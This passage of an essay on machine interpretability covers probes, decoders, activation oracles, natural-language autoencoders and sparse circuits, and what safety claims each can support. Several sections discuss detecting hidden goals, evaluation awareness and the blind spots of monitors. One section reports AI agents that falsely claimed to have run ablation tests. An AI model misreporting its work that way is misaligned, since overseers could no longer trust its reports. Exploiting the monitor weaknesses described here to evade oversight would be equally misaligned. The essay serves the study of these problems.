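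It is also unclear what the players learned. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so someone could improve just by learning to look for strange, slow plans. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. In the network experiment, they addressed the same problem by training the student on random positions for comparison, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A better test would be to teach half of the players with puzzles for one concept and the other half with a mixture of AlphaZero's moves, then give everyone the same new puzzles.

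One of the concepts is close to ordinary chess. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

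Chess players have a name for every part of this plan, and only the combination is unusual. But Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept, and they say it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who trained on it solved 0 of 4 puzzles before training and 2 of 4 afterward. This is some evidence that the concept can be translated into human terms, although the researchers could not translate it themselves.

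We can't tell from the experiment how many alien concepts AlphaZero has. Many of the discarded directions probably represented familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, but any concept that couldn't be taught would have been discarded too. People might also be unable to learn a concept that passed the first filter, because the student was an earlier version of the same network, with the same architecture and inputs.

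Schut and colleagues chose chess champions as pupils because AlphaZero's concepts might be only slightly beyond them. They drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone. If a beginner, or even a champion, failed to learn from the puzzles, that wouldn't show that people can't learn the concepts, because either might succeed after learning something in between.

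### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn a concept from examples without having a name for it, but a name makes the concept easier to discuss and build on. For example, chess players use the word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would be fine if they could pass, but any move makes things worse. Once someone knows the word, they can think about how to put an opponent in zugzwang without going through the definition each time.

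*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for communication between people and machines. Some would stand for machine concepts that people need to learn, and others for precise human concepts that people want machines to learn. A good word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. "Good move" would be too broad for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, and a word for that exact position would be too narrow.

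Researchers can add a word to a language model by giving the word its own embedding, which is a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues added one word that controls how long a model's answers are and another that makes repeated answers more varied. These experiments show that a new word can be a useful control, but people already had the concepts of length and variety, so these are examples of people teaching a machine. Teaching a network's concepts to people is harder, because we can't add an embedding to a person's brain.

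The proposal still addresses a weakness in how researchers label features. As Schut and colleagues note, describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it resemble old ones. An interpreter who has to choose an existing word for AlphaZero's plan may settle on "sacrifice" and overlook the pawn that makes the sacrifice work. With an invented word, readers at least know that they don't yet understand it. But the word would only identify the concept, without explaining it, unless it came with examples and tests on new ones.

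### Physics that physicists can't follow

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science". He considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Malone's *AI's black box problem* (2026) raises a similar worry about answers that we can't, or don't, understand. The difference between "can't" and "don't" matters, since a solution may remain obscure only because nobody has studied it for long enough.

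Krenn hopes that tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break difficult solutions into manageable chunks. This would help if people could replace each chunk with a short summary, as programmers do when they use a function without rereading its code. It wouldn't help with something like the patternless table, because dividing the table into pieces doesn't make it any shorter.

Philosophers have a more general version of the concern, which is that a network may succeed because it has found real features of the world that are opaque to us. Adversarial examples make this possibility easier to take seriously. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to an oracle's prophecies. We might trust an oracle because it has been right before, but nothing about the subject itself would give us a reason to believe it. They also mention Edmund Husserl's complaint that specialisation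 had left nobody with a unified understanding of science. They suggest that advanced AI might leave nobody who understands the latest advances in even one discipline.

The chess method may not transfer to physics. Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, wants to teach people at least some of what networks have learned, but Newsroom America reports that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. As a partial substitute, a physicist could look at the start of a simulated flow, guess where vortices will form, compare the guess with a network's prediction and try again. With enough practice, the physicist might develop a feel for what the network has learned. A chess player can win games with that kind of feel, but a physicist also has to explain the method to colleagues, who would want more than accurate guesses.

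### Is history a fair guide?

People have learned many concepts that once seemed impossible. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 40. He found 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. By the ordinary rules of algebra, their product is 25 − (−15), which is 40. But no number Cardano knew could be the square root of −15, and he thought the result useless. About 250 years later, mathematicians began to draw such numbers as points on a plane, where multiplying by √−1 is a quarter turn. Engineering students now learn this in a few lessons and use it to analyse electrical circuits.

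Cardano's example suggests that we shouldn't call a concept alien just because the best experts of the day can't make sense of it. He could follow every step of the calculation and lacked only a good way to picture it. Perhaps a better picture would also help people understand some of the directions in AlphaZero that nobody can describe.

But history is a biased sample, because we remember the strange concepts that people eventually learned and would have no record of any that nobody could learn. Every historical example also began with a person. Whoever first drew √−1 as a quarter turn had a human memory and human eyesight, so other people could be expected to learn it too. We can't assume the same of a concept that formed in a network with thousands of neurons per layer.

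Cardano had nobody to ask, but researchers can give AlphaZero as many positions as they like and see immediately whether they have guessed its move. Schut and colleagues suggest also letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected those moves, which their experiment didn't allow. This could make learning much faster, but there is no reason to assume that people would always learn a network's concepts before engineers replaced it.

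## How should activations and circuits be read when the encoding may be unfamiliar?

A researcher who looks for a quantity in a network and doesn't find it has learned only that the network doesn't encode it in the form they tested for. Suppose a network stores the hour of the day as a point on a circle, with 15° between one hour and the next. A linear probe trained to report the hour as a number from 0 to 23 can't do better than an R² of about 0.61, because no weighted sum of the point's two coordinates rises steadily from 0 to 23 and then drops back to 0. A probe that read the angle would get every hour right, but a researcher who tried only the linear probe might conclude that the network keeps just a rough record of the time.

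The best protection against misreading an unfamiliar encoding is to list several possible encodings beforehand, train a probe of the same size for each, and compare the probes on examples left out of training. Levy and Geva did this with number bases, and relabelling Othello discs as "mine" and "theirs" turned a poor linear probe into a nearly perfect one. Comparison also keeps us from concluding that a network uses a particular base just because one probe succeeds, since probes might read numbers equally well in every base.

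Failed interventions can also mislead. Researchers often steer language models as Fear and colleagues steered Walrus, using a steering vector, which is the average difference between activations with and without a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this method on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions and where the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. So if the differences point in many directions, a failed intervention is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the behaviour.

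### How much work did the decoder do?

A researcher who tries more encodings, or uses a more flexible decoder, is more likely to find something that the decoder itself produced. A puzzle from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how this happens. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. The obvious method is to check the shapes, check the faces and compare the two results.

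Now imagine a network whose middle layer stores s, which is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and r, which is 1 if the final answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The last layer outputs r and ignores s. Nothing in the middle layer records whether the faces match, but a decoder can work it out with the rule

f = 1 if s = r, and f = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shapes match and the faces don't. The network stores s = 1 and r = 0, and the decoder reports f = 0. The researcher then tests the obvious method by changing s to 0 and keeping f at 0. The decoder converts this edit back into the values the network stores, s = 0 and r = 1. The network answers yes, as the obvious method would when neither pair matches. The test succeeds for every input, even though the last layer never compares anything. The decoder makes the comparison, which is the entire last step of the method the researcher claims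 to have found.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this problem is general. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some reversible decoder lets the network pass every test of this kind, in which intermediate values are swapped between runs on different inputs. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer gives different inputs different activations, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, this works because the activation still identifies the input, so a powerful enough decoder can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and produce an activation that leads to the required output.

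They also trained such decoders. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a small reversible neural network as the decoder, the match between this algorithm and the language models reached 100 per cent, even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the decoder could only rotate the activations, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

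When Sutter and colleagues tested one of the flexible decoders on names that weren't in its training data, it did badly, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. In a version of the shapes-and-faces puzzle, no decoder scored far above 50 per cent for one of the three algorithms they tried. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* emphasises how hard these decoders were to learn, but the difficulty seems to have affected only that algorithm.

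The same paper accepts that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm, but argues that a good explanation must also predict what happens on new inputs. A child who solves the puzzle by comparing two judgements should still succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. The paper cites a study in which variables found with linear decoders helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in another currency. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is a better test than a high score on familiar examples, because a decoder that has memorised its training data will fail it.

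Description length is a way to measure the decoder's work. Suppose a colleague has a network's activations for 1,000 inputs, and we want to send them a yes-or-no property of each input. Sending the answers directly takes 1,000 bits. A linear probe with 10 weights of 8 bits each takes 80 bits, and if it is right 90 per cent of the time, correcting its errors takes about 469 more. A neural decoder with 5,000 such weights takes 40,000 bits, even if it never makes a mistake. The quantity to compare is

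total length = length of the decoder + length of the corrections.

The linear probe reduces the total to 549 bits, so the activations must have supplied much of the answer. The neural decoder is more accurate, but it is large enough to store the whole list of answers 40 times.

Sutter and colleagues mention description length as one of several proposals from an older, unsettled debate about probes. That length depends on how we encode the weights, and a network might really use an encoding that takes a long time to describe. Reporting the accuracy of decoders of several sizes, alongside the same figures from a network with random weights, is therefore more informative. In the mango task, simpler and simpler decoders matched the algorithm perfectly as training went on, which is better evidence than the largest decoder's perfect score. Gambhir and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole models,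 comparing a model's interpretability to the length of its description.

### What survives a change of encoding?

A researcher can also start by looking for properties that don't depend on the choice of axes. One such property is the number of independent variables, which is why Chen and colleagues could find four variables for a double pendulum without being able to name them all. Another is the overall shape. If the activations for the hours of the day form a closed loop, with 23:00 next to midnight, a smooth, reversible change of encoding can stretch or bend the loop but can't turn it into a line with two ends.

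Symmetries survive too. Consider a mass on a spring for which a quarter of a cycle turns position x and velocity v into v and −x. The state (3, 1) becomes (1, −3), then (−3, −1), then (−1, 3), and then (3, 1) again. The mixed encoding from earlier, which stored (3, 1) as (7, 4), gives (7, 4), (−1, −2), (−7, −4), (1, 2) and (7, 4) again. The numbers are unfamiliar, but they still repeat after four steps. If T is the step in the original encoding and g is the change of encoding, the new step is gTg⁻¹, and

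(gTg⁻¹)⁴ = gT⁴g⁻¹,

which changes nothing if T⁴ changes nothing. Someone who knew only the mixed numbers could therefore discover the quarter-cycle symmetry without knowing which mixture was the position.

Causal effects also carry over, as long as the researcher translates the edits along with the activations. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. The other properties are limited too, because different concepts can share them. Months and hours both form loops, and many pairs of physical quantities have two dimensions. Even an untrained network will often turn a loop of inputs into a loop of activations, so researchers need to compare with random networks here too. These properties can rule out wrong descriptions before researchers agree on names, but choosing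 between the remaining descriptions takes further experiments.

### Asking another model to translate

People can't try every encoding in a large model by hand, so researchers increasingly train language models to read activations. The simplest of these models label neurons. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained more general readers, which receive a model's activations along with a question in plain English, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. Such an oracle is usually a copy of the model it reads, with some additional training.

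An oracle can infer the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this shortcut with better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible from its activations. This and other changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

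In one test, Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle to name a secret word that a model was not revealing, and its answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. They then asked for ten answers per item and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed. The accepted answers were right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of the items had one. Agreement is therefore a useful filter for anyone who can do without an answer in most cases, although it can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently.

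An oracle also needs someone to ask the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions reached an R² of 0.6 to 0.8.

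The method was useful in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Probably no one would have thought to ask an oracle about that. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the guess independently of the descriptions.

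Some argue that a weaker model could read a stronger one, because recognising a concept in an activation may take less ability than using it. This would help safety, since researchers could use a reader they already trust. But oracles and verbalizers are usually copies of the model they read, so their results hardly test the argument. A weaker reader might also lack the stronger model's concepts and replace them with the nearest ones it has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a different reason to trust a verbalizer: training rewards it for describing the activation, so it may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't.

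### Catching errors without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims, and that further training didn't make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

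These checks all concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what a model believes are harder to check, but researchers can change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of one activation suggested that Claude planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

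The researchers used another approach to test whether the descriptions could show that Claude suspected it was being evaluated when it hadn't written so. They had no known answers to check against, so they looked at whether mentions of the suspicion changed under conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. The descriptions mentioned it in 4 per cent of transcripts from ordinary internal coding work, compared with more than 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never voiced the suspicion. Mentions became more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and less frequent when they steered it away. They also tended to fall when the prompts were made more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about evaluation, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

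Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote about ships whenever an activation concerned cats, and about trains whenever it concerned dogs. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn the code and rebuild every activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse. That makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but the code of ships and trains would survive both paraphrasing and translation.

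Some experimental results support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a similar system by Chalnev, the descriptions could be used to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can worsen performance on some auditing tests. They reduced false claims with several changes, including using activations from more than one layer and position. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of unsupported claims by having the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit a description.

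A more direct check is to build cases where the right answer is known. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) generates stories and marketplace scenes from fixed templates, so researchers know what information each activation could contain and can mark each claim in a description. But a reader that is accurate on templates may be unreliable on a model's own plans. If the whole investigation is automated, the automation needs checking too. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes AI agents that claimed to have tested the effect of removing parts of a network when their code showed they had not.

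### Training networks to be legible

Engineers can also make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which leaves fewer ways to spread a computation across the network. To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as many parts as they could without losing accuracy. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. They were also necessary, since removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

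*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained individually, which wasn't true of ordinary models. Explaining weights one at a time is much closer to reading a program line by line than anything researchers can do with a dense network.

Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser makes a model of a given size worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Models of that size are tiny by current standards. As a possible way around this limit, they trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations and those of an existing dense model. A bridge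 is a decoder too, so its complexity matters, but a linear map can do little computation by itself.

In physics, designers can build known symmetries into a network. The energy of an isolated molecule doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces, so a designer might give the network the distances between atoms instead of their coordinates. Two atoms at (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart, and still 5 apart after a quarter turn moves the second one to (−4, 3). A network that receives only distances can't make its answer depend on the direction of the axes, and researchers can know this without examining its activations.

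Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off in such choices between a model's ties to existing knowledge and its ability to adapt. If someone switches on an electric field, the molecule's orientation may start to matter, but the network has no way to represent orientation. Building in knowledge also doesn't make the rest of the network readable. They point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has biological knowledge in its design but is still extremely difficult to interpret.

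### What can a safety argument rest on?

A developer might argue that a model is safe because it has no hidden goal. Showing that there is no such goal is harder than finding one. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a reading method detects 80 per cent of hidden goals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of models without one. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

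But researchers have to measure the detection rate on models in which they planted a goal. If goals that arise naturally are encoded differently, and the method detects only 20 per cent of them, finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has such a goal from 10 per cent to only about 9. A positive result is easier to follow up because researchers can edit the suspected goal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

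Existing models trained to read activations miss things for ordinary reasons. Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle tended to answer "No". On a test for flattery, its answers were right half the time, no better than chance, but its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a flattering example above an honest one 83 per cent of the time. Further training can also leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) calls blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the variant of Claude with the hidden goal of satisfying its graders' biases. Descriptions of a layer just before the middle mentioned this goal, but descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't. They add that a verbalizer may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even when other tools can detect it.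 Their method also takes too much compute to apply to every token of a long transcript.

The kind of evidence therefore limits what can be claimed. A simple probe backed by a successful intervention can show that a model uses a quantity on the inputs tested, which is enough to justify monitoring that quantity. Dimension, shape and symmetry can refute a proposed account of a network, but they are too general to show that a goal is harmless. A description written by another model is a good reason to investigate, as it was with the Russian answers, but should not be relied on by itself. Weight-sparse circuits come closest to supporting a claim that something is absent, because a small, fully explained circuit that does a task without help is unlikely to contain an unnoticed step. Even then, the claim covers only that task, so a circuit for closing brackets is not evidence about deception. A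 built-in symmetry can rule something out completely, but nobody knows how to express "has no hidden goal" as a symmetry.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that complex systems are hard to read in this way. Nobody explains a storm by listing the movements of air molecules, and a short explanation of a model with billions of weights must likewise leave out nearly everything. What it omits could be what matters in an emergency. This objection is serious for any plan that depends on a complete account of a large model, but less so for a plan that needs only a few quantities, since forecasters can warn of a storm from the pressure and the wind.

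Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, no longer hopes to fully reverse-engineer models but still thinks partial reading is worthwhile. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with him, detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should be a real help if other safety techniques fill the gaps. A method that misses a plan because of an unfamiliar encoding will probably keep missing it, even if the plan stays active for five steps. If the misses were independent, with a 10 per cent chance at each step, such a plan would escape notice only once in 100,000 times. A second method therefore helps most if it relies on different assumptions about the encoding.
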